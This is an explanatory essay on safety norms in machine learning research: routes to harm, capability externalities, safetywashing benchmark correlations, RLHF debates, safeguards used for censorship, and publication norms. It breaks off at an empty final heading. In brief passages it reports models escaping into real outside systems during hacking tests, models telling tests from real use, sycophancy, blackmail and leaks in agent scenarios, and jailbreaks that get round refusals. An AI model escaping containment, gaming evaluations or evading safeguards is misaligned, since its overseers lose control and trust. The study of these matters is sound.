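# Safe research tasks and safety norms in machine learning

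## What machine learning research involves and where it can do harm

Machine learning is the branch of computer science concerned with software that learns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Its research ranges from proving results about small algorithms to building systems that write software and operate computers on their own. Much of this work endangers nobody, but some of it could do serious harm. Researchers have no agreed test for identifying dangerous projects before they start, and even a good test would achieve little unless researchers expected one another to use it.

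### Making and testing a model

A machine learning model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a procedure that uses them to turn an input into an output. To set the weights, a training program feeds the model an example, measures how wrong the output is, changes the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. General-purpose models, which handle many kinds of task, train on billions or trillions of examples.

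The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, divides training into two stages. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a model with broad knowledge. Post-training adapts that model to particular uses. In reinforcement learning, a common post-training method, the model attempts a task, and the training program strengthens whatever led to a good result and weakens whatever led to a bad one. People can judge the results, or an automatic check can do so in mathematics and programming.

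A model's capabilities are what it can do. An evaluation is a test that measures a model's capabilities or how it behaves. Evaluations supply much of the evidence about whether a model is dangerous. But according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, performance in tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk afterwards, and models now distinguish tests from real use more often.

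A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, so a model loses the label as better ones appear. Developing one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers now routinely connect these models to web browsers, files and other tools, which turns them into agents, systems that pursue a goal through a series of actions with little supervision. An agent can do something irreversible while the experimenter is away, whereas a model that only prints text can do little until somebody reads it.

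### Who does the research

Universities publish most AI papers, while companies build most of the leading models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey, attributes 68.1% of AI publications in 2024 to academia and 11.5% to industry. Of 95 notable models from 2025, 87 came from companies and one from a university, though the research group Epoch AI selects these models by hand and the list is not exhaustive. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95. Academics who study the most capable systems therefore depend heavily on what a few companies disclose, and outsiders know especially little about models that companies use only in-house.

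Conferences bring the two groups together. Researchers submit papers, volunteer reviewers judge them, and acceptance at a large conference matters a lot for a researcher's career. The best attended is the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, or NeurIPS. NeurIPS (2025) reported 21,575 submissions to that year's meeting, of which it accepted 5,290. It had 21,921 technical reviewers and 641 ethics reviewers, or about one ethics reviewer for every 34 submissions. Reviewers can stop a paper that should not be published as written, but the experiment is usually over by then, and they don't see work that companies never submit.

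### Safe research and safety research

A research task is safe if its conduct, outputs and effects on later work are all unlikely to cause serious harm. Safety research is defined by its topic, which is preventing harm from AI systems. The two terms are easy to confuse, but a project can be safe, safety research, both or neither.

Machine learning research can be safe without being about AI safety. For example, a student might train a small classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, to recognise diseased tomato leaves in photographs. Adding anomaly detection, so that the classifier flags unrelated photographs such as one of a shoe, is safety research and is also safe. A company that trains a more capable general-purpose model and publishes the weights without testing them is doing research that is neither safe nor about AI safety.

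Safety research that is itself dangerous causes the most confusion. Testing whether a frontier model can break into computer networks is meant to protect people, but it requires letting the model try. In 2026, models from Anthropic, Google and Meta got into real outside systems during tests of this kind. A test that goes wrong can do the same harm whatever its purpose. A protective purpose may even make people less careful, if colleagues approve a project with little scrutiny because the word "safety" is in the title.

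### Four routes to harm

Research can do harm by advancing general capability, spreading knowledge or models, causing accidents during experiments, or producing protective methods that people misuse.

Harm from improving general capabilities is the hardest to trace. Any harm from a faster training method comes later, through models that other people build with it. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, a guide to analysing catastrophic risks from AI, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) argue that a more capable model can avoid more failures, but it can act more destructively or serve a malicious user better. Safety research can also increase capabilities, a side effect they call a capabilities externality.

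Published papers and model weights can do harm through the people who read or download them. Developers cannot recall released weights, and users can remove the safeguards more easily than from a model that stays on a company's servers. Even when the weights stay private, others can copy some of a model's capability through distillation, which means training a weaker model on its outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes researchers who produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples.

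Accidents can happen even if the research is never published and no one tries to misuse it. They result from failures of containment, the measures that keep a model under study from reaching systems outside its test environment. A researcher needs a great deal of containment when giving an agent a hacking task, but almost none when studying a classifier on a laptop.

Protective methods can be misused because knowing how to prevent a harm often includes knowing how to cause it. Chemists can use a model that predicts toxicity to discard poisonous compounds, but someone else could reverse its score to find the most poisonous ones. Hendrycks and Mazeika count machine learning for drug discovery among the techniques that have already extended what is possible with chemical weapons. The same problem exists in software security. In one competition, an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities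 in real software, and a list of vulnerabilities is as useful to attackers as it is to the developers who fix them.

A single project can do harm by all of these routes. Suppose a team builds a new evaluation of hacking skill. Other developers may train their models to score well on it, which would make those models better at hacking. The paper may describe working attacks, and a criminal group may use the published test environment to practise. The model being tested may also escape during a run, and checking containment addresses only this last risk.

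### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Safety engineers in older industries have a way of breaking such dangers into parts, and Hendrycks and Mazeika apply it to AI:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

A hazard is a source of danger, and the hazard term in the equation covers both how severe and how common it is. Exposure is the extent to which people, property or systems come into contact with the hazard. Vulnerability is how easily the hazard damages them. The multiplication sign only indicates that the factors interact, and the equation is not meant for calculating with actual numbers. For example, the owners of a chemical plant can reduce risk by using less dangerous chemicals (hazard), building far from towns (exposure) or giving workers protective clothing (vulnerability).

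With the tomato classifier, the hazard is a wrong label, the exposure is a handful of growers, and their vulnerability depends on whether they look at a plant before pulling it up. All three are small. But if a manufacturer installs the same weights in ten thousand automatic sprayers that act without a human check, the hazard is still a wrong label, while exposure and vulnerability rise sharply.

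The hazards of a frontier model include its ability to find software flaws, write malicious code and give expert-level laboratory instructions that could help somebody make a biological weapon. Exposure depends on whether researchers run the model on an isolated machine, connect it to the open internet or release it for anyone to download. The vulnerability lies mostly outside the laboratory, for instance in a hospital that has not updated its software. Researchers can do little about that vulnerability during an experiment, so most of what they can do at that stage is limit exposure.

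Hendrycks and Mazeika also give an extended version that divides the product by the ability to cope. A grower who loses plants can cope by replanting, but if people lost control of a very powerful AI system, their ability to cope might be zero, which would make the risk unlimited.

The same action can lower one factor in the equation and raise another. For example, publishing a tool for finding software flaws lowers vulnerability by helping owners fix the flaws, but increases the hazard by giving attackers the tool too. People who disagree about whether to publish it can use the equation to identify what they disagree about, but not to determine who is right.

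It also leaves open how unlikely harm has to be before a task counts as safe. Engineers often express reliability in "nines". A system that succeeds with probability *p* has *k* = −log₁₀(1 − *p*) nines, so 90% is one nine and 99.99% is four. If each of the 21,575 papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2025 had come from a project with four nines of safety, meaning a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a serious accident, we would expect about two accidents. For dangers that could permanently curtail humanity's future, Hendrycks and Mazeika hold that no fixed level of reliability is good enough, because even one failure would be irreversible.

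### What counts as safety research

Researchers also disagree about which work qualifies as safety research. To count safety papers, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks trends in AI research, defined the field as research focused on making AI systems perform their intended functions, with minimal adverse side effects, in real-world use. Analysts labelled a sample of articles using this definition, and ETO then built a classifier to reproduce their judgments across a large collection of English-language papers. ETO calls the resulting figures estimates and acknowledges that informed people could define safety research differently.

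Two philosophers, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, set out to say what the term ought to mean. On their account, a project belongs to AI safety just in case it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. The two definitions give these results for some typical papers:

| Subject of the paper | ETO | Harding and Kirk-Giannini |
|---|---|---|
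| Making a classifier robust to manipulated inputs | In | In |
| Reducing racial bias in a credit-scoring model | In | In |
| Training models without exposing private data | Usually out | In |
| How wide use of AI might destabilise governments | Out, as too indirect | In, if the aim is prevention |
| Licensing of models that take large amounts of computation to train | Doubtful: governance measures count, but policy papers are less likely to | In |
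| A research agenda for AI governance | Usually out | In |
| Explaining a refused loan so that the applicant can contest it | In, as explainability | Out, unless it also aims to reduce harm |
| Helping a robot coordinate with human co-workers | In | Out, unless it aims to reduce harm |
| A more efficient general training method | Out | Out |

When the two definitions disagree, Harding and Kirk-Giannini's is more often the broader one, but ETO's includes some work that theirs excludes. ETO includes whole technical topics, such as explainability, regardless of the author's motive. Harding and Kirk-Giannini classify work by its aim, so they exclude work mainly concerned with justice for people already harmed, the legitimacy of power, or the good that AI might do.

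They are really arguing against people who confine AI safety to catastrophes from future systems, or who treat it as a branch of safety engineering. They say these narrow definitions hide connections between problems. For example, language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in their pre-training text, so it makes little sense to put the two problems in separate fields. This argument is good, but their practical one is weaker. They compare imagined research communities and prefer the one that ranks projects solely by how much harm each should prevent, adding that this community would still prioritize work on catastrophes if that work were expected to prevent the most harm. That community is almost certain to come out best, because they assume it knows how much harm a project will prevent. Real funders mostly have to guess, so a cruder rule might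 serve them better.

The apparent size of the field depends on how it is defined. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,780 papers on AI safety with 1,770 on AI ethics. They took the ethics papers from the proceedings of two conferences. They found no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to AI safety, so they added 1,397 papers from laboratories and individual researchers to an earlier collection of 383. They left out blog posts, where much of the newest safety work appears. A good part of the ethics papers would also count as safety research under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition.

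Neither definition separates safe projects from unsafe ones. Harding and Kirk-Giannini list reinforcement learning on human preferences as safety research, and it fits ETO's category of alignment with human values and intentions. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite it as an example of safety work that makes models more capable in general, because users prefer smarter models.

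## When safety research also makes models more capable or easier to misuse

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on human preferences. People compare pairs of the model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and a training program then adjusts the first model until the second one rates its answers highly. Safety researchers did much of the early work because they wanted models that do what people mean. The method made models behave better, but it also gave companies a much better product, and researchers still disagree about whether the safety benefits justified that.

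### Capabilities externalities and differential progress

Capabilities externalities are gains in general capability that safety research produces as a side effect. Hendrycks and Mazeika use "general capability" to mean things like accuracy on typical tasks and reasoning on typical problems.

Differential progress means improving safety by more than capability gains alone would have improved it. Anomaly detection in image classifiers is one example. The more accurately a classifier labels ordinary photographs, the better it tends to be at flagging unfamiliar ones, so raising accuracy also improves safety somewhat.

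Suppose, hypothetically, that a five-point gain in accuracy usually brings a two-point gain in anomaly detection. A method that produces just these gains only follows the trend. A method that adds five points of accuracy and six of detection beats the trend by four points, but the added accuracy is a large externality. A method that adds four points of detection without changing accuracy also beats the trend by four points, and it has no externality.

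Hendrycks and Mazeika want researchers to measure their work's effects on both safety and capabilities, and to improve what they call the safety-capabilities ratio. They advise more cautious researchers to avoid externalities entirely. Taken literally, the ratio is a poor guide, because a project that yields one unit of safety and no capability has an infinite ratio and so ranks above a project that yields ten units of safety and one of capability. The better choice depends on how much harm a unit of capability does. If it cancels out *x* units of safety, the bigger project is worth 10 − *x* and is the better choice if *x* is below nine. Nobody has a good estimate of *x*, and much of the disagreement about externalities is about its size.

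### The risk sheet

Hendrycks and Mazeika also drew up a 15-question form, the x-risk sheet, on which authors assess how their own paper affects existential risk. It combines written answers with boxes to tick.

| Part of the sheet | What authors write | What authors tick, if it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term impact | How the work should reduce existential risk; which hazards it reduces directly; which background factors it improves, such as safety culture; a future scenario in which it saves many lives | The findings are fragile; no practical system could do the task much better than people; the approach depends on human reliability; it trades off strongly against capability or profit |
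| Balance of safety and capability | Why the work helps safety more than capability; one way it could speed up capability or catastrophe | It advances a usual capabilities task; it helps with general goals such as prediction, efficiency or planning; general cognitive ability predicts the skill in people; safety improves along with capability or because of it |
| Other | Clarifications and doubts | |

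A tick counts against the work but doesn't settle anything on its own, and the sheet has no total score.

One of their completed sheets covers adversarial training, which is training a model on inputs that an attacker has altered to fool it. The method lowers accuracy on ordinary images and makes training more expensive. These drawbacks reduce the concern about externalities, but the sheet also has a tick for competitive pressure, because companies have little reason to adopt a method that makes their product worse and that rivals may skip.

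Another sheet shows how much depends on the author's judgment. It covers a set of 25 text adventure games for testing whether agents behave morally, a project Hendrycks and Mazeika themselves worked on. The team sped up text generation in a widely used software library so that the experiments would run in reasonable time. The sheet lists this as a contribution to capability, but the box for efficiency and similar goals is unchecked. The stated reason is that other tools already gave similar speedups. That reasoning is plausible, but any author could apply it to any side effect.

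### Measuring whether a safety benchmark tracks capability

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues, including Hendrycks, replaced this kind of judgment with a measurement. The title is their term for presenting gains in capability as gains in safety.

They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled the scores so that each benchmark had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, which stops a benchmark with widely spread scores from dominating. They then applied principal component analysis, a method that finds the weights, one per benchmark, for which the weighted sum of scores varies most from model to model. That sum is the capability score:

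Capability score = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*₁₂

Each *z* is the model's rescaled score on one benchmark, and each *w* is that benchmark's weight. The weighted sum alone accounted for about 71% of the variation in benchmark scores among the chat models. Among the models listed, it ranged from −7.56 for a very small Qwen model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

Next they took a safety benchmark, flipped its scale where necessary so that higher always meant safer, and computed the Spearman correlation between safety and capability scores. Spearman correlation compares only the order of the models. It is 1 if both scores rank the models the same way and −1 if the rankings are exactly opposite. As a check, they repeated the calculation with each model's total training compute, in FLOP, in place of the capability score.

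An invented example with five models shows what the result can tell us. Rank 5 is the most capable or the safest.

| Capability rank | Safety rank on test X | Safety rank on test Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 |

With *n* models and a difference *d* between each model's two ranks, the correlation is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

For test X the squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. For test Y they add up to 30, so ρ = 1 − 180/120 = −0.5.

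The correlation of 0.8 means that the more capable of these models mostly do better on test X, so a developer could probably raise its ranking by building a bigger model. It doesn't show that capability causes safety, since the richest companies may spend the most on both computation and safety training. It also doesn't show that the property test X measures is worthless.

The correlation of −0.5 means that the more capable models tend to do worse on test Y, so making models more capable looks like a poor way to improve the score. But test Y might not measure safety at all. If a benchmark ranked the five models at random, more than a fifth of the possible orders (27 of 120) would give a correlation of −0.5 or lower, and 8 would give even 0.8 or higher. Five models are therefore far too few to distinguish a real relationship from chance.

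### The 2024 results

Ren and colleagues used two yardsticks. Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another, so a safety benchmark near that level is hard to tell apart from a capability benchmark. They treated anything below 0.40 as low. These are some of their results for chat models, most of which are now long out of date:

| Benchmark | What scores well | Correlation with capability |
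|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Good conversation, as rated by a language model | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | Answers that users prefer | 0.62 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 0.78 |
| ANLI | Reading tasks chosen to fool earlier models | 0.82 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not falling back on stereotypes | −0.37 |
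| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to get round safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. The negative correlations at the bottom of the table matter more for safety, because they concern problems that were worse in more capable models. Ren and colleagues correctly say that weapons benchmarks are not prone to safetywashing, since building a better model doesn't by itself improve the score. But WMDP's correlation of −0.88 is as strong as any in the table. WMDP is a capability test with the sign reversed, so a benchmark that isn't prone to safetywashing may still measure capability.

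Whether a model appears better calibrated can depend on the metric. Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure, the Brier score, is the sum of a calibration error and the average of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that the model is right at a given level of confidence. Lower scores are better. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence has a Brier score of 0.24, while one that is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence scores 0.09. Both are perfectly calibrated, and the second scores better only because it is more accurate. In language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for calibration error alone.

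Researchers can avoid some of this confusion by comparing versions of the same model with and without a safety method. Ren and colleagues think researchers can't be relied on to do this. They point out that researchers on image corruption once used metrics that controlled for capability but later moved away from them. Google DeepMind has also reported part of the BBQ bias benchmark as a safety result, though the benchmark's creators included that part only for comparison. Ren and colleagues therefore prefer benchmarks designed to discount capability.

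A property that improves with capability may still protect people. For example, a model that repeats fewer medical myths misleads fewer patients, even if it does so only because it is more capable. Ren and colleagues answer that such properties will probably improve anyway, so safety researchers should work on problems that will persist. That is sensible advice if the improvement comes in time, but a hospital that installs a model this year has to deal with the errors the model makes now.

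### What later studies found

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for the main analysis. It also found that some benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability than to one another. Model rankings on BBQ accuracy, often the only bias result in recent commercial releases, were closer to rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks. The pattern held for models from before and after October 2024.

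They also found that safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing often disagree, and that two benchmarks that both use a language model as the judge can resemble each other more than two that share a subject. A low correlation with capability might therefore reflect the scoring method. Desai and colleagues add that weak agreement doesn't prove a benchmark is bad, because safety may depend on the task and the user in ways that reasoning doesn't.

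*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested benchmarks for AI agents and found that correlations from small samples of models were misleading. In the first seven models, two safety measures seemed to trade off against each other, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. One of the benchmarks, R-Judge, asks models to read records of what an agent did and decide whether each is unsafe. The share of harmless records that a model correctly passed had a correlation of 0.85 with general knowledge in the first nine models, but only 0.16 in twenty. When the same answers were scored by accuracy on harmful and harmless records together, the correlation was 0.71. Whether R-Judge looks like a capability benchmark therefore depends on which score a researcher reports.

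Wang and colleagues also compared general knowledge with how reliably models avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. The correlation was −0.44 across 21 models and −0.16 across 40, but there is too little data to tell whether it really changed. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily models acting as agents take dangerous actions, reports a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and general capability. It measures capability by Chatbot Arena rating, which Ren and colleagues had examined as a safety benchmark for alignment. Researchers still disagree about whether some benchmarks measure safety or capability.

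The 2024 test has still had some practical use. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) used Ren and colleagues' data and code to choose benchmarks that don't simply track capability. Three jailbreak tests gave such similar rankings that the researchers averaged them into one score.

### The argument for avoiding externalities

Hendrycks and Mazeika's case for preferring work with low externalities, together with what Ren and colleagues add, comes down to five premises:

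1. Greater general capability can make models safer or more dangerous, and nobody can be confident which effect will win.
2. Capability will keep advancing without help from safety researchers, because so many other people work on it.
3. Some dangers will not go away as models become more capable.
4. Researchers can reduce those dangers without adding much to capability.
5. They can tell which projects do so.

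If all five are true, a safety researcher should usually choose the project with the smaller externality.

The second premise also weakens the argument. If the field is so crowded that one more contribution hardly matters, then a safety paper's accidental contribution to capabilities hardly matters either. The argument holds only if safety researchers have unusually important ideas about capability, or if they bring attention and money to ideas that others would have neglected. RLHF is the example people usually give.

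The evidence for the third premise is good for knowledge that could help somebody build weapons, but weaker for behaviour such as blackmail. Some researchers object to the fourth premise, saying they need more capable models to study the dangers that matter most. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that safety researchers can work on plenty of neglected problems now and wait for others to build the models. They also reject the idea that a company with good motives should race ahead, because they doubt it could keep its lead and think the same resources would do more good in safety research. Their replies are persuasive against deliberately building more capable models, but less persuasive when greater capability is a side effect of otherwise valuable work.

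The fifth premise is the weakest. Ren and colleagues found that plausible verbal arguments were poor predictors of which benchmarks would correlate with capability. Their test only partly solves this problem, because it rates benchmarks, while researchers have to choose between projects. A method can raise the score on a benchmark that doesn't correlate with capability and still make the model more capable. To find out whether it does, researchers have to measure the same model's capabilities before and after applying the method, which they can only do once they have developed it.

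### Human feedback, robustness and interpretability

RLHF looks bad by this standard because it rewards competence as well as good behaviour. Scores on the two human preference benchmarks correlated with capability at 0.79 and 0.62.

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, published two months after ChatGPT's release, Christiano (2023) defended having worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) from 2017 to 2020. Christiano argued that RLHF was not very important commercially at the time, since training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well and cruder fixes could deal with obvious problems. One commenter found this argument baffling and called RLHF approximately the only difference between ChatGPT and the earlier GPT-3. The commenter guessed that ChatGPT had advanced capabilities as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have, by raising OpenAI's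 value and starting a race between Google and Microsoft, and credited RLHF with most of that effect.

The $10 billion figure is a guess with no calculation behind it. It also overstates RLHF's contribution, because ChatGPT used a newer underlying model than the original GPT-3 and anybody could try it for free. Another comment on the same post offers a better defence, arguing that the team behind ChatGPT already specialised in reinforcement learning and would probably have built RLHF or something equally good without the earlier safety work. If so, safety researchers brought RLHF forward by some months or years, and the harm depends on how much that time was worth, which nobody has measured.

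The dispute also shows a gap in the definition of an externality. Much of the alleged harm came from a pleasant, reliable product attracting customers, which led investors to pay for larger models. Testing a model's accuracy before and after RLHF would not detect this. Yet almost any useful safety work raises commercial value, because people buy products they trust. If that were enough to rule a project out, researchers would have to avoid the work that helps users most. It makes more sense to count commercial value against a project only when it is likely to change how much companies invest.

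Robustness means working properly under attack or in unusual conditions, and robustness projects differ widely in how much they also improve general capabilities. Scores on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that classifiers often get wrong, had a correlation of 0.98 with accuracy on ordinary images, compared with −0.42 for scores on images that an attacker had altered by small, calculated amounts. Adversarial training against such attacks usually lowers accuracy, although Hendrycks and Mazeika note that a few related methods have improved language models overall. Robustness can also be worth a lot of money, since a driverless car that handles unusual situations better is both safer and easier to sell.

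Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model and why it produces its outputs. Ren and colleagues left it out of their test because it had no well-established benchmarks. In exchanges soon after ChatGPT's release, defenders of interpretability said they knew of no leading model whose accuracy came from it, while others pointed to new model designs it had inspired. Better explanations of a model's failures should help developers fix them, and some of those fixes will make models more capable. The effect on capabilities has probably been small so far, but it could grow if interpretability starts to work well.

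### Critch's objection

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, thinks it is a mistake to look for a technical field that is always safe to work in. On this view, no advance in AI is inherently safe, because the result depends on who gets it and what they do with it. Someone can ask an obedient model to help build a dangerous one. Interpretability can speed up development, and a truthful model will give true answers to people with harmful plans. Companies also use almost any method that makes models better at doing what people want, often immediately, to ship products and build internal tools.

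Critch doesn't conclude that faster progress is always bad, because delay might let computing hardware accumulate until a later system could suddenly exploit all of it. Critch advises researchers to think through who will use their results and how, but offers no simple test.

Critch is right that no field comes with a guarantee, but fields can still differ in risk. If you think advanced AI is more likely to cause a catastrophe by ignoring instructions than by obeying the wrong people, you can reasonably expect research on obedience to help, even if you don't know who will use it. If you are more worried about dictators, you have much less reason to expect the same research to help. Both judgments depend on a view about society as well as one about machine learning, and you can't get the view about society by measuring externalities in a laboratory.

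### Safeguards as tools of censorship

Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper subtitled "The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit", that the techniques for stopping a model from explaining how to build a bomb work equally well for stopping it from discussing a massacre. The paper won the award for outstanding position paper at ICML, a leading machine learning conference (LMU Munich, *ICML 2026*, 2026).

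They go through the three stages at which developers control a model:

- Before training, developers filter the text. This takes enormous resources, but a model can't repeat what it never learned unless somebody supplies the information later.
- After training, developers use RLHF or written principles to shape what the model will say. Whoever picks the raters or writes the principles decides what counts as a good answer.
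- While people are using the model, developers can add hidden instructions or block certain outputs. This is cheap and quick, though it leaves the model's knowledge intact.

Techniques for making models safer can also be used to censor or slant their answers. Chinese companies filter training text with lists of forbidden keywords. China's internet regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of them concerning political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Journalists saw the Chinese model Yi-large generate an answer critical of Xi Jinping, then replace it with a refusal. In the United States, Elon Musk publicly promised to fix answers he disliked from the chatbot Grok, and its tone soon changed, apparently because of new hidden instructions.

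Every safeguard suppresses something, so Ball and Hackemann have to define misuse. They count a use as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, such as freedom of expression, or if it serves a few powerful people at the expense of users who can't see or challenge the decision. Some cases, including hate speech laws, remain hard to classify, but the definition covers the examples above.

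These cases show that people use alignment methods for censorship. They are weaker evidence that new alignment research makes censorship worse, because keyword lists and hidden instructions are crude tools that a censor could build without it. Governments can also ban a model outright, as Ball and Hackemann acknowledge. Better research probably matters most for subtler control, such as a classifier that recognises a political idea however the user phrases it, or training that makes a model slant its answers without refusing any questions. Keeping research secret would help little, since the developers and governments that Ball and Hackemann worry about already have the basic methods.

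They want alignment research to continue, because models without safeguards would help criminals and hurt vulnerable users. They recommend independent audits, benchmarks for political bias and suppressed information, competition between models, and public education. They also want researchers to discuss misuse seriously in their papers. Audits are of little use when the government is the censor, so they emphasize tests that outsiders can run without the developer's cooperation.

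Ball and Hackemann's argument is most troubling for safety research that adds little to general capability. Work on making refusals harder to bypass is an example. It barely improves general capability, and in 2024 more capable models were no more resistant to jailbreaks, so by Hendrycks and Mazeika's standard it is close to ideal safety research. But Ball and Hackemann point out that jailbreaks can also give people living under censorship a fallback, much as a virtual private network lets them reach blocked websites, and a method that reliably stops jailbreaks takes away that fallback too.

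## When publishing a result or releasing a model creates the risk

Secrecy can do little to stop censors from using the alignment methods they already have, but researchers can still choose what to release about a new result, when, and to whom.

### What researchers can take back

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, analysed how publishing AI research affects misuse. They expect it to matter most to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use a result but could not have found it themselves. Who falls in that zone depends on what researchers release:

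| Release | Who gains most | Can researchers withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| An idea | Capable groups that had just missed it | No |
| Code | People with less skill, since experts could rewrite it from the paper | Only the official copy |
| Data | People who could not collect it themselves | Only the official copy |
| Trained weights | People who could not afford the training | Only the official copy |
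| Use of a model on the developer's servers | Whoever the developer lets in | Yes, though users keep its outputs |

Publishing an idea without the code and weights prevents unskilled attackers from using it at first. But Shevlane and Dafoe warn that other people often build on a published idea and make it easier to use.

### When disclosure helps defenders more than attackers

Shevlane and Dafoe look only at deliberate misuse, not accidents. They also leave out the general benefits of open science, so a paper that helps attackers somewhat may still be worth publishing.

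Publication adds little danger if attackers would have got the result anyway, by discovering it or by learning it from one another. Researchers often also justify publishing by saying that another group will soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this excuse and want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make. Otherwise, two laboratories with the same dangerous result could both publish it, each because it expects the other to. That makes sense as a rule for a field, but when a researcher knows that a rival is about to publish the same result, holding back protects nobody.

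Attackers must also be able to use what they read. A paper with working attack code may be all they need, but other papers may be useless to them without money, equipment and years of training. Some defensive knowledge can also help attackers. For example, they can learn how to avoid a detector by studying its design.

Publication helps defenders if it tells them something they didn't know, if it gets more people working on a solution, and if a solution exists and reaches everyone who needs it. Software flaws are relatively easy to fix, because a vendor can often write a patch within weeks and send it out automatically. Flaws in physical locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. Defenders gain even less from publications in nuclear engineering. In the 1960s,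 publishing a centrifuge design for enriching uranium would have helped countries build bombs, but it wouldn't have helped anyone build a better shelter.

### Why the rule for software flaws may not carry over

People who find a software flaw usually tell the vendor first and the public later, typically after 90 days, with a possible 30-day extension. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) gives three conditions for this to work. Attackers must not already know the flaw, the vendor must be able to patch it before somebody else finds it, and attackers must need a while to work out the flaw from the patch.

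Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that AI misuse would fit this pattern, because much of it exploits the way people live. Criminals once used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone. The vulnerability was that people recognise one another by voice, which no software patch can fix. Software that detects fake voices might help, but it could require monitoring private calls and would sometimes flag real voices. Attackers can also run their fakes through a detector and use only the ones it misses. In experiments with Grover, a model built to write fake news for research, the articles left after such filtering were harder to detect.

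In many of these cases, the defenders are large technology companies with their own AI researchers, so they may learn less from a paper than a small criminal group would. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication would worsen misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security.

Their examples are mostly fake text and voices. Hacking has since become a much bigger concern, and the argument about social habits applies less to it because software flaws can still be patched. But AI has weakened the 90-day rule in software security too. Landolt and colleagues report that attackers can now turn a patch into a working attack in hours rather than days or weeks. AI agents can also find the same flaw independently and cheaply. Attackers therefore learn less from a published flaw than they used to, but defenders also gain less time when a flaw is kept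 secret.

### From GPT-2 to the restricted releases of 2026

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote plausible text, but held back the weights of the larger versions for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It released them in stages over several months and called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Two master's students at Brown University soon built and published their own version to show that the delay was futile. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, first criticised the delay by arguing that such models weren't dangerous. When Socher's team published a similar model, Socher argued that such models were dangerous and that this was a reason for openness.

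When companies restricted access to several models in 2026, they had a clearer idea of what defenders would do with the extra time. In April, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave selected partners early use of Claude Mythos Preview to look for software flaws. Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser before the public release, about ten times as many as with the previous model. Developers also restricted models for biology, such as GPT-Rosalind, which CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026), a summary of an April magazine article, mentions alongside Mythos.

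Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that in late August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that a few days later OpenAI said it would release its Astra model broadly but limit the strongest hacking capabilities to trusted testers at first. Early access to GPT-2 had given defenders little to repair, but a browser maker with early access to Mythos could fix hundreds of flaws.

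### The December 2026 cryptography findings

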